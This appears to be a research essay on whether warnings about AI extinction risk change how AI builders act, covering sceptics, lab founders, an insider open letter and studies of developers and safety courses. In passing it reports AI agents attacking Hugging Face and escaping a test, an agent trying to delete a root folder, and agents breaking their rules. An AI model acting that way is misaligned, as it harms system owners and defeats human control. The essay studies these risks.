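Some safety advocates treat scepticism mainly as a failure of knowledge or character. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists several kinds of sceptic, including people who are experts in the wrong subject, have not read the literature, have heard only weak versions of the arguments, or have careers that depend on AI. Sceptics of all these kinds exist, but someone with a conflict of interest can still be right, and Gates's 40 unpersuaded researchers gave reasons that deserve an answer.

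Many of them expected engineers to deal with the problem as part of their normal work, by testing AI and fixing what goes wrong before release, as companies do with other products. This is a reasonable view for an engineer, since most successful technologies were developed this way. But a sufficiently capable system might cause harm during the tests. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. A sceptic can reply that everybody survived and that OpenAI now knows what to fix, which is how engineering normally improves. The disagreement is about whether the first serious failure will be small enough to learn from.

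Other researchers doubted that AI would have dangerous goals, because its designers would choose objectives that did not produce them. Several pointed out that people also fail to do what others intend, and civilisation copes. Still others thought misuse was the greater danger. One of Field's respondents was less worried about an evil AI than about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". This last objection is about which danger to work on first, and reading more about instrumental convergence may not change it.

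Forecasts drew the angriest comments in Field's survey. One respondent complained that people extrapolate naively from a graph, and that by the same reasoning transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows. Trends do end, and the training runs of the largest models did stop growing at the rate many people had expected. But a trend that eventually ends could do so before or after AI becomes dangerous.

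Some objections are weaker now than when they were made. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI. One wrote that language models couldn't reason well enough to produce new knowledge. By March 2026, Kestin and Soares could cite AI systems that had made new contributions to theoretical physics and had become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers still thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. That may be true, but it is less reassuring than it was, because 47% also thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within two years.

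Experts disagree even when they think carefully about the future for a long-running project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone that unsure can understand a warning and reasonably remain unconvinced.

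### Why worried people keep quiet

A builder's colleagues may also make it awkward to take the warning seriously. A researcher who had worked in the AI lab of one of the largest technology companies recalled in 2022 that mentioning AGI safety there was a faux pas, even over lunch. It distracted people from their work and implied that the work was harmful for reasons they had never considered their responsibility. It also lowered the speaker's standing, because colleagues associated the subject with an online community they disliked.

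The researcher thought that most engineers learn which moral questions matter from the people around them, not from arguments. Fairness, for example, became a respectable subject in machine learning because many people outside the field already cared about it. On this view, a better essay on existential risk won't achieve much until an engineer's colleagues consider the subject respectable. This is one person's recollection of one workplace, but it would help explain why anonymous surveys find much more concern than the researcher heard at lunch.

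Someone who worked at MIRI described a related difficulty. AI researchers want their work to sound both important and respectable, but nobody can talk concretely about AGI without sounding like a science-fiction writer. So they argue about definitions, talk vaguely about curing cancer, or say that AGI will arrive "someday". Earlier researchers made this worse by promising too much. Their funding collapsed in the so-called AI winters, and their successors learned not to make grand predictions.

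Money must play some part, as Yampolskiy emphasises, but the same MIRI employee thought it a small one, because most researchers could discuss AGI without coming close to losing their jobs. A more ordinary barrier came up in Gates's interviews, where researchers who had no interest in working on alignment often said that it wasn't their problem, since they had other skills and priorities. Many assumed that governments or the leading companies were taking care of it, and an independent developer has even more reason to assume this.

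Builders have since become less silent about the risk, at least at the leading laboratories. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then publicly put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. He was speaking for himself and considered the risk from current models low (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026).

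Coxon also wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He thought that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well, but that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" them. If he is right, two groups of highly skilled builders have heard much the same warnings but differ in how seriously they take them, and technical knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference.

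It is hard to know how typical such people are. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at the first two, put the chance of human extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. But Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts, engineers who dismiss the risk had little reason to take part, and Palisade acknowledged that safety teams were overrepresented.

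### Arguments or progress?

The main arguments about uncontrollable AI are old. I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines long before Yudkowsky founded his institute, and Bostrom's book brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014. The most eminent researchers had years to consider these arguments, which suggests that arguments alone were not enough to convince them.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has described his surprise at how soon AI might arrive. In a TED talk quoted by International Business Times Australia, he said that researchers had expected it to take "decades or centuries" but that it might now be only a few years away. On this account, he mainly changed his estimate of how much time was left. A flaw that would be a curiosity if the machine were a century away becomes urgent if the machine may arrive before one's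 students graduate.

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. He too pointed to timing, saying that people had never before created beings that "may soon be smarter than us", but he was explaining his current view rather than how he had reached it.

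Paul Christiano is a useful comparison because he must already have known the arguments. He had worked on alignment for years, and one of the eight pieces that Gates and Burns tested was an introductory talk of his. In September 2026 he said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that month that the company's internal results, which are of a kind most builders cannot see, had made him more confident that rapid progress could continue until AI was improving itself.

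The AI Impacts surveys suggest that progress convinced many researchers that powerful AI was closer, but not that it was much more dangerous. In 2022 the median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047, by far the largest change in the series. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported that the typical answer to its questions about extinction was already near the divide between 5% and 10%, and in 2023 it was 5%.

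Persuading builders probably takes both arguments and progress in AI. Gates found that researchers who thought AGI would never happen were less likely to accept the arguments about its dangers, and progress removes that obstacle. But someone who has never heard of alignment may be impressed by a new model without worrying about it. A warning that a builder dismissed in 2022 could still affect how they interpret AI agents escaping from a test in 2026.

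The people most open to persuasion may be those who have just seen an AI do something they thought impossible. By then they may already be using it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to teach builders early.

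## Do people who believe the warning stop building?

The coverage formula assumes that every builder persuaded by a warning holds back. But someone can hear that AI might end the world, believe it, and decide to build AI themselves. If enough people do this, warnings increase the danger.

### How a warning can recruit builders

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explained in Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* how a warning about AI can lead someone to help build it. The warning asks people to accept that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it too fast could be dangerous. The first claim is easier to understand, so someone may accept only that one and try to help the right country or company build AI first.

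Karnofsky calls this the "competition" frame, which focuses on who builds powerful AI. In the "caution" frame, a race could leave everyone worse off, including the winner. He wrote that he had seen reactions like the friend's in several significant cases but felt he shouldn't give examples, so nobody else can check them. He worried most about governments, because he thought their officials were preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries.

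A person who accepts both claims may still start building. If a careless team could kill everyone, and the leading teams look careless, a careful person has a reason to overtake them. This reason gets stronger as the warning gets more convincing.

Warnings may also attract money. In September 2026, experts told the Associated Press that the AI companies' calls for caution might appeal to investors before the companies sold shares to the public (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A technology powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds powerful enough to make a lot of money. Fear about jobs can also motivate people to build AI. Qureshi, summarising a podcast about the beliefs of AI researchers, says one of their motives is to secure their own future in case everyone else ends up in a "permanent underclass".

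Some invented numbers illustrate how much recruitment would cancel a warning's benefits. In the crowd of 1,000 builders, a warning that dissuades 81% cuts the average number of unsafe attempts from ten to 1.9. If the same warning creates 810 new builders who are just as careless, the average is back to ten. A broadcast that reached 10 million people outside the field would create that many if about one in 12,000 of them started building. If the recruits were half as likely as other builders to go ahead unsafely, because they believed in the danger, about one in 6,200 would have to start building to bring the average back to ten.

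Nobody knows how often warning people about AI leads them to build it. Karnofsky disagrees with the argument that raising awareness has so far done more harm than good by increasing investment in AI. He advises explaining how an AI could turn against the people who made it, since that danger gives nobody a reason to build it first. Targeted education has an advantage because most of its audience are already builders and a teacher has time to explain this danger.

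### Did warnings help to found the leading laboratories?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had mattered to OpenAI's founding. Yudkowsky is one of Altman's best-known critics, so Altman may have enjoyed saying this, but his claim is consistent with Transformer's report that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was part of why the founders started the company.

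Yudkowsky's influence on DeepMind came earlier. According to *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025), he inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders, influenced the investor Peter Thiel's early bets on AI, and helped to connect Thiel with the company. It is less clear that he did any of this by warning about AI. He started out wanting to speed up the "singularity", the point at which machines more intelligent than people transform the world, and only later became a pessimist. An investor could easily have come to share his excitement about AI but not his fear of it.

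Anthropic's founders knew the warning well. Years before he became the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei discussed AI safety in person with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei asked whether a Google vision system built with something like a neural network would already be unsafe to put inside a larger AI. He doubted that an AI with such parts would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky was happy to use a well-understood learning algorithm for perception but was much more worried about parts that choose actions or modify the system itself.

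Yudkowsky also said he had never had much hope of handing a random AGI project results that would make its AI safe. He thought its builders would need to have worked with far more concern from the start than any AI project showed at the time. Amodei went on to build AI after having the kind of long, personal, technical discussion that someone trying to educate builders might hope for.

Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. They disagreed with OpenAI about its direction, including how it released and sold its models, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post that people there "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our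 Lives*).

If Altman and Coxon are both right, the warning helped lead two groups of people to build AI. It helped inspire OpenAI, and a second group, also worried about AI, then started building partly out of concern about OpenAI as a rival.

### Would they have built it anyway?

All of these founders might have built AI without hearing a warning. They were ambitious and well connected, and deep learning was already working before OpenAI existed. But Fortune (2025) reported Altman saying that "it's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that pursuing it then could have ruined a career. If so few respectable people were willing to work on AGI, whatever persuaded those few may have mattered a great deal. Altman was describing his own boldness, though, and founders tend to exaggerate the odds they faced.

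The stories also come only from people who built something. They leave out people like a physics student who read *Superintelligence* and decided to stay out of AI. The founders' accounts are decent evidence that warnings lead some people to build AI, but they can't show whether warnings attract more builders than they deter.

Some of those who joined brought safety work with them. McGill (2025), in *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence*, summarises Hagey's reporting that OpenAI researchers read Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, and that Thiel warned Altman in 2023 that Yudkowsky had persuaded half the company's staff. This is second-hand, and Thiel was presumably exaggerating. But a laboratory whose founders and staff had never heard of alignment would probably have hired fewer people to work on it.

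How much good a careful newcomer does depends on what happens to the other laboratories. Suppose five laboratories each have a 20% chance of going ahead unsafely, so the chance that at least one does is 67%. Then a sixth joins that is twice as careful, with a 10% chance of going ahead unsafely.

| What the careful newcomer does | Chance that at least one laboratory goes ahead unsafely |
|---|---|
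| Never starts | 67% |
| Joins, and the other five carry on as before | 71% |
| Joins, and the other five copy some precautions (18% each) | 67% |
| Joins, and one careless laboratory drops out | 63% |
| Joins, and the other five speed up and cut corners (25% each) | 79% |

Even a careful new AI developer adds some danger if the others carry on as before. To offset this, it has to make the others slightly safer or replace one of them. If it makes them hurry instead, it does much more harm. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic tend to argue that each company's progress pushed its competitors to hurry.

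Dated evidence would help settle the question. Letters and notes from before a founder heard the warning would show what they already planned to do. For companies, a historian could check whether rivals responded to a newcomer by adopting its precautions or by bringing forward their own releases. The best evidence about individuals would come from random selection. If a safety fellowship had twice as many good applicants as places and drew lots, researchers could follow both groups for ten years and count how many people in each went to work on making AI more capable. Until someone collects evidence like this, the claims that warnings mostly create builders and that they mostly create safety researchers both rest on anecdotes.

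### What the insiders signed

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI research might soon become automated, with "a real risk" that AI would then advance faster than people could understand or control it. Because competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for everyone to slow down together.

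*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) points out that the letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of all signers stayed anonymous. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. Willison later saw a count of 1,324.

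Seventy people added comments, and their views differed. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down in case it became so. Both can keep working in AI without contradicting their views. It is harder to say this of Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who works in operations at Anthropic. She called building things smarter than humans, when nobody knows how to keep them under control, "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Nicholas Joseph leads the pre-training of Anthropic's models, which is some of the work that a slowdown would affect. He wrote that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down.

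Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, thought that solving the risks was "fundamentally a coordination problem, not a knowledge problem". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made a similar diagnosis. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Only some kind of enforcement helps, because a company that learned the others were worried too would still gain by racing while they slowed down.

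But a company whose leaders think they might die in the race may not want to win it. They might gladly slow down if they were sure the others would, and race only because they aren't sure. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In such a game, knowledge about the other players can be enough to get everyone to slow down. Jeff Klingner of Google seems to have meant this when he wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone in the laboratories, in America and in China, sees that everyone else wants to slow down too. If he is right, the letter itself may do some good, though on Axios's account it will do little until somebody builds the tools it calls for.

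### Their reasons for carrying on

Several people who stayed at the laboratories, or joined them, gave alarming estimates that autumn. Evan Hubinger, who put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%, also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), his colleague Samuel Marks added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The most worried employees therefore tend to be senior people who have stayed, which suggests that worry alone does not make people stop building.

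Some people who believe the warning may keep building because they think leaving would not reduce the risk. Suppose a company's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if they carry on, and at 11% if they stop and a less careful rival takes their place. On those estimates, they should carry on, even though a 10% chance is horrible. A warning that convinced them the figures were 20% and 21% would not change the decision. The decision depends on the difference between the two figures, but a warning about AI in general is usually about how large they both are.

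An employee can reason in much the same way, since the company will hire somebody else. Staying also offers some influence. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, while writing that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone built it without better alignment (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Unlike a board member, most engineers can't vote against a training run, and their influence may amount to raising concerns in meetings.

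Pay makes leaving harder. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that other AI researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had done so after years of work, and so presumably after collecting their shares. They may have become worried only then, or some may have been worried for a while and waited.

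Some people who say "10%" may not mean it as a literal estimate. Axios suggests that inside a lab the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who only means that they can't rule out catastrophe will feel less pressure to quit than someone who believes the chance is one in ten. Still, Axios also notes that almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

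Coxon is the clearest example of someone who believed the warning and stopped. He signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July and resigned on 8 September, after three years of pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* reports that he left the industry. Yet he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what the pressure to race would do later, and he thought people used excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster.

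Coxon's resignation probably had little direct effect on how fast Anthropic trained its models. But Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* partly credits the resignation with bringing fear of AI into the mainstream, though Amodei himself cited AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face. So leaving can also be a form of influence, at least for someone who leaves early and publicly, but the hundredth researcher to resign will not reach as many people. Coxon was also worth listening to because he had spent three years building AI, which makes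 it hard to use him as an argument against joining a laboratory.

### Are the reasons good ones?

Every company can justify building AI by arguing that its rivals are more careless. If two companies each think the other is more reckless, both keep building, even if both believe that the risk would fall to 2% if they stopped together. Each also has to guess how much worse the world would be without it, and a company about to sell shares has billions at stake and so an incentive to guess high. The unilateralist's curse also applies, because the people who most overrate their own carefulness are the most likely to found a "careful" laboratory.

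Promises to stop have not held up well. In 2023 Anthropic committed not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. Exame explains that the company might have had to pause while its competitors continued. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the policy as a pledge to stop building if the tools exceeded the company's ability to control them. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. The founders knew the warning, believed it and wrote down in advance what they would do about it, but the commitment still lasted less than three years.

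The Center for AI Safety made this change one of its main criticisms of Anthropic in its "MisAnthropic" statement of 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the signers wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They called the company "not a safe AI company" and accused it of lobbying for rules that served its own interests. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, said the company boasted to investors that self-improvement was a competitive advantage. Anthropic's stock-market filing did describe a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

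Some of the signers had other reasons to dislike the company. They included a co-founder of xAI, a competitor, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent accelerationist who presumably objects more to the company's warnings than to its building AI. The statement is also about the company's conduct and is not a test of its models. Anthropic had answered Coxon in September by saying that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). That could well be true and is compatible with everything Hubinger said, because even the best safeguards in the industry may not be good enough.

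Belief in the warning has led to some restraint. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Amodei promised outside evaluators, and Altman quickly did the same. But Amodei also said that "pacing does not mean halting". The companies are taking these precautions while they continue to build, and they came after an accident, so it is hard to credit the warnings alone.

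### Rules, norms and pay

If builders already believe the warning, a teacher needs to know what else could change their behaviour. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes extrinsic measures from intrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures, such as laws and financial incentives, push AI researchers to choose beneficial designs even if they don't want to, while intrinsic measures make them want to. Intrinsic measures include developing a norm of taking care, having someone researchers respect talk to them about safety, framing messages so that safe design appeals to engineers, and attaching a stigma to careless work.

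Baum argued that intrinsic measures matter at least as much, partly because they can determine whether a rule works. Laws that require people to clean up after their dogs mostly succeed even though police rarely enforce them, while a ban on burning the American flag might lead people to burn more flags in protest. Baum used these examples because there was little research on promoting beneficial AI, so the argument is more a sensible analogy than a finding about AI researchers. It does support Sotala and Yampolskiy's worry that developers who see safety rules as a nuisance will follow only the letter of the rules.

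Psychologists have found that rewarding people for something they already enjoy or care about sometimes makes them less willing to do it for its own sake. A bonus for each completed safety test might therefore lead researchers to complete many tests but be less curious about what the tests missed. At the leading laboratories, though, the larger sums come from company shares, which encourage employees to help the company get ahead because that makes the shares more valuable.

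Baum notes that extrinsic measures generally presume that developers don't want to do the right thing, but the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for help building the brake. A rule that applied to all their companies would probably meet less resistance than most rules do, but it would still need more enforcement than the dog laws. A dog owner who ignores those laws gains little, while a company that secretly ignored a slowdown could take the lead. The other companies would know this and be tempted to cheat first.

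We can tell whether a builder lacks knowledge or the right incentives by asking what they would do differently if they became certain that the warning was true. A hobbyist who learned that their agent could break out onto the internet could disconnect it that evening. They would lose some convenience, but they have no investors to answer to. Many accidental builders are in this position, so they may well lack only knowledge, and teaching them costs less than regulation. The heads of pre-training at large laboratories have mostly heard the warning already. Another lecture about extinction won't do much to change their plans, but they might slow down if they had proof that their competitors were doing so.

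The hardest case is a talented student who has not started building AI. She faces little pressure from competitors and could still choose another career, so a warning can change what she does, but it could as easily lead her to join an AI laboratory as to avoid one.

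## Does teaching developers about risk change what they build?

Talks and interviews sometimes change what builders believe, but that reduces the danger only if builders then act differently, such as by giving an agent fewer permissions or holding back a release. Researchers have rarely measured whether builders do.

### What agent developers notice and miss

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All had built AI agents for users and had already tried to make those agents safer, so they were probably more aware of risk than most developers. Each ranked five risks that applied to their product, then took one risk their team had worked on and listed its causes, consequences and the safeguards against both.

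The developers mostly noticed risks that could ruin their own product. Nineteen worried about inaccuracy, because an agent's errors build up over a long task. Sixteen worried about actions that nobody could trace or explain, and 14 about leaks of company secrets or personal information. In one serious case, a security team caught an agent trying to find and delete a root folder, which contains everything else on a system. Another developer admitted that an agent could break the rules it had been given.

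The developers said much less about harms to society, such as lost jobs and the loss of users' privacy, though both were among the public's main worries in an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries. These harms rarely came up at work, where discussions of risk were about whether the product would function and whether people would adopt it. Lee and colleagues don't conclude that the developers were ignorant of the harms.

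Someone who wants to teach developers about existential risk can start with agents that ignore their rules. Such an agent is a small example of an AI that people can't control, and developers already care about the problem because it spoils the product. It will be harder to interest them in a danger that would never drive customers away.

The developers also had little guidance. Nine said that agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or experts. One had "zero resources available", and another complained that there were no senior colleagues to ask. IBM did have an AI ethics board and tools for managing AI risks, though Lee and colleagues did not assess how well these covered agents. A good course would help most with this lack of guidance.

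### Why they leave known risks alone

Most of the other obstacles had little to do with knowledge. Twenty-two of the 35 developers said safeguards took too much engineering work, and 15 said some risks belonged to another team or fell outside their job. One, who regarded regulation as somebody else's concern, said, "I'm the tech guy." Ten mentioned competing business priorities, and nine a lack of time.

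Twelve developers said that safeguards made their agent perform worse. An agent is useful because it can choose its own actions and adapt to surprises, and most ways of controlling it limit those abilities. One team replaced much of its agent's freedom with a fixed sequence of steps. So a teacher who tells developers to restrict their agents is often asking them to sell a less impressive product.

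A course also couldn't have taught these developers a reliable method for every risk, because some risks don't have one. Seventeen developers worried that their safeguards were inconsistent. Many used a second language model to check the first, and the second could also make mistakes. But a short course could easily teach the simple safeguards they described, such as asking the user before deleting anything, making actions reversible, and giving the agent only the tools it needs.

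Outside pressure did make some developers act. Eleven prioritized risks that could lead to legal or financial penalties, and laws such as the EU AI Act helped motivate them. This fits Baum's view that rules and personal motives both matter.

These are developers' own accounts of their work at one large company. Independent developers may find it easier to restrict an agent because they have no clients to disappoint, but they also lack a security team to notice dangerous actions, such as an agent trying to delete the root folder.

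### A code of ethics that changed nothing

Professional bodies have long tried to influence programmers with codes of ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of one large body, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined being a lead developer at a fictional company and decided what to do in 11 short scenarios, most of them drawn from dilemmas programmers had described online.

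The researchers told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any of the vignettes.

The code may still have an effect despite this result. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, sampling error could move the difference on any one vignette by about 19 percentage points. In a vignette about intellectual property, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose one option, compared with 50% of the others, and even this gap was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment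 tested whether the code added anything to a general reminder.

A more interesting side result came from a vignette that resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Among the 105 professionals, only one mentioned the scandal, and 42 were willing to write the software.

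McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases may work better than giving them a code of ethics. If so, a course for people who build agents should spend more time on the attack on Hugging Face than on principles. But students' knowledge of the Volkswagen emissions scandal wasn't randomly assigned, so those who knew about it may already have paid more attention to ethics, or may have recognised the question and given the respectable answer.

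A vignette can't show what people do at work. Participants had two options and an "unsure" button, with no deadline and no manager waiting for the code. They predicted what they would do, and some may have been wrong. Volkswagen's engineers objected to management about the software but did not go to the authorities. They could have given a good answer on a questionnaire and still worked for a company that cheated.

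### What ethics courses seem to do

A semester of teaching might do more than a page of rules. Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure whether computing students notice ethical problems and feel able to act on them (*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, 2025). They gave a refined version to 464 students and professionals in the United States and asked each whether they had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism.

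People who had taken such a course scored higher on some of these measures. They also believed more strongly that technology alone can solve problems, which is roughly the opposite of what most ethics teachers want. The same side effect could be dangerous in AI safety, because a student who learns about alignment and concludes that it is a technical problem clever people will solve may feel freer to build AI.

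It is too early to blame the courses, because this was a survey, not a trial. Students who choose an ethics course may differ from those who don't, and people tend to make themselves look good when answering questions about ethics. Padiyath and colleagues did find that people with higher scores on some measures were more likely to report ethical action at work, but they point out that taking action may have raised the scores.

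### When anyone can copy the code

Open-source developers publish code that anyone may use and change. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 people involved in an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are videos that replace one person's face with another's. A 2019 study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent. The project's leaders publicly opposed this use, so they did not need a course to learn about it.

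The project's members thought they could do little to prevent misuse of their deepfake software. Their licence let anyone use it for any purpose, a principle that programmers call "Freedom 0". They had considered a filter to block pornography and a watermark to mark videos as fake, but anyone could delete these from the code. They expected that if the restrictions annoyed people, somebody would publish a copy without them, and users would move to a community with no ethical rules. Some members also argued that deepfakes would have spread without their project, or that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting.

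Some of this is true, but the argument is too convenient. One of the leaders who regretted having no control had helped choose the licence that gave it up. Another participant pointed out that most people who want to make such videos don't understand the software, so a filter would stop many of them even if a good programmer could remove it. A safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone, at least when each misuse harms one person rather than the whole world.

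The leaders refused to help people who wanted to make pornography, and banned them from the project's forums. But one leader sometimes saw evidence of such use in crash reports and ignored it, because the reports helped him improve the software. The project's public statement on ethics was partly a response to outside pressure, after Google removed the project from its search results and GitHub put it behind a login page.

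A company that keeps its software on its own servers can refuse a customer, add a filter or withdraw the product. A single employee usually can't make those decisions but can try to persuade the people who do. Widder and colleagues give the example of Google, which decided not to renew a military AI contract after its staff protested. An open-source developer can decide alone, but loses most of that control after publishing the software.

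Employees and people who publish AI models can both hold somebody else responsible. The IBM developer who called himself "the tech guy" held his organisation responsible, and the deepfake developers held their users responsible. An employee may benefit most from learning how to argue for a safeguard to a manager. Someone who publishes AI models needs to hear about licences, filters and staged releases before the first release, because the advice is nearly useless afterwards.

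Developers of open AI models make similar arguments. One developer interviewed for *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) wanted a licence under which the owner takes no responsibility for what others do with a model, and said he had no control over who abused it. Some others pasted generic legal disclaimers into their documentation. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found that when developers advised users of their models on reducing risks, they most often suggested doing a risk assessment. Much of the advice was too vague to act on. A course that taught developers to document risks could easily lead to more disclaimers and vague advice without making any model safer.

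### Courses and fellowships in AI safety

Several organisations now teach AI safety. BlueDot Impact runs online courses of 25 to 40 hours, ARENA trains machine-learning engineers for safety research, and MATS pairs researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks. They mostly judge themselves by how many graduates go on to work in AI safety.

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 graduates, or 37% of that year's participants, now work roughly full-time on AI safety. Eighteen of the participants already did so when the course began. BlueDot estimates that 20 of the 123, or about 6% of all participants, would not be working on AI safety without the course, and that it helped another 85 find good opportunities sooner. The 6% figure depends on what graduates said in a survey and on the career plans they had described beforehand.

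BlueDot Impact claims more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, complains that BlueDot does not define an impactful role or explain how it calculated the 25% figure.

MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years. It says 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. But it chooses its fellows from many good applicants. According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in the summer of 2026. Many of those it turned away may also have gone into safety work.

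Low response rates add to the uncertainty. Richards reports that in a 2024 survey of alumni from MATS's first four programmes, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but only 72 people, or 46% of alumni, replied. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

Thomas-Walters, who specialises in evaluation, audited 17 AI safety programmes, including these three. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She singled out ARENA and MATS as programmes whose reports give more modest figures and admit their limitations. ML4Good, another training programme, responded by publishing its own assessment, and it plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

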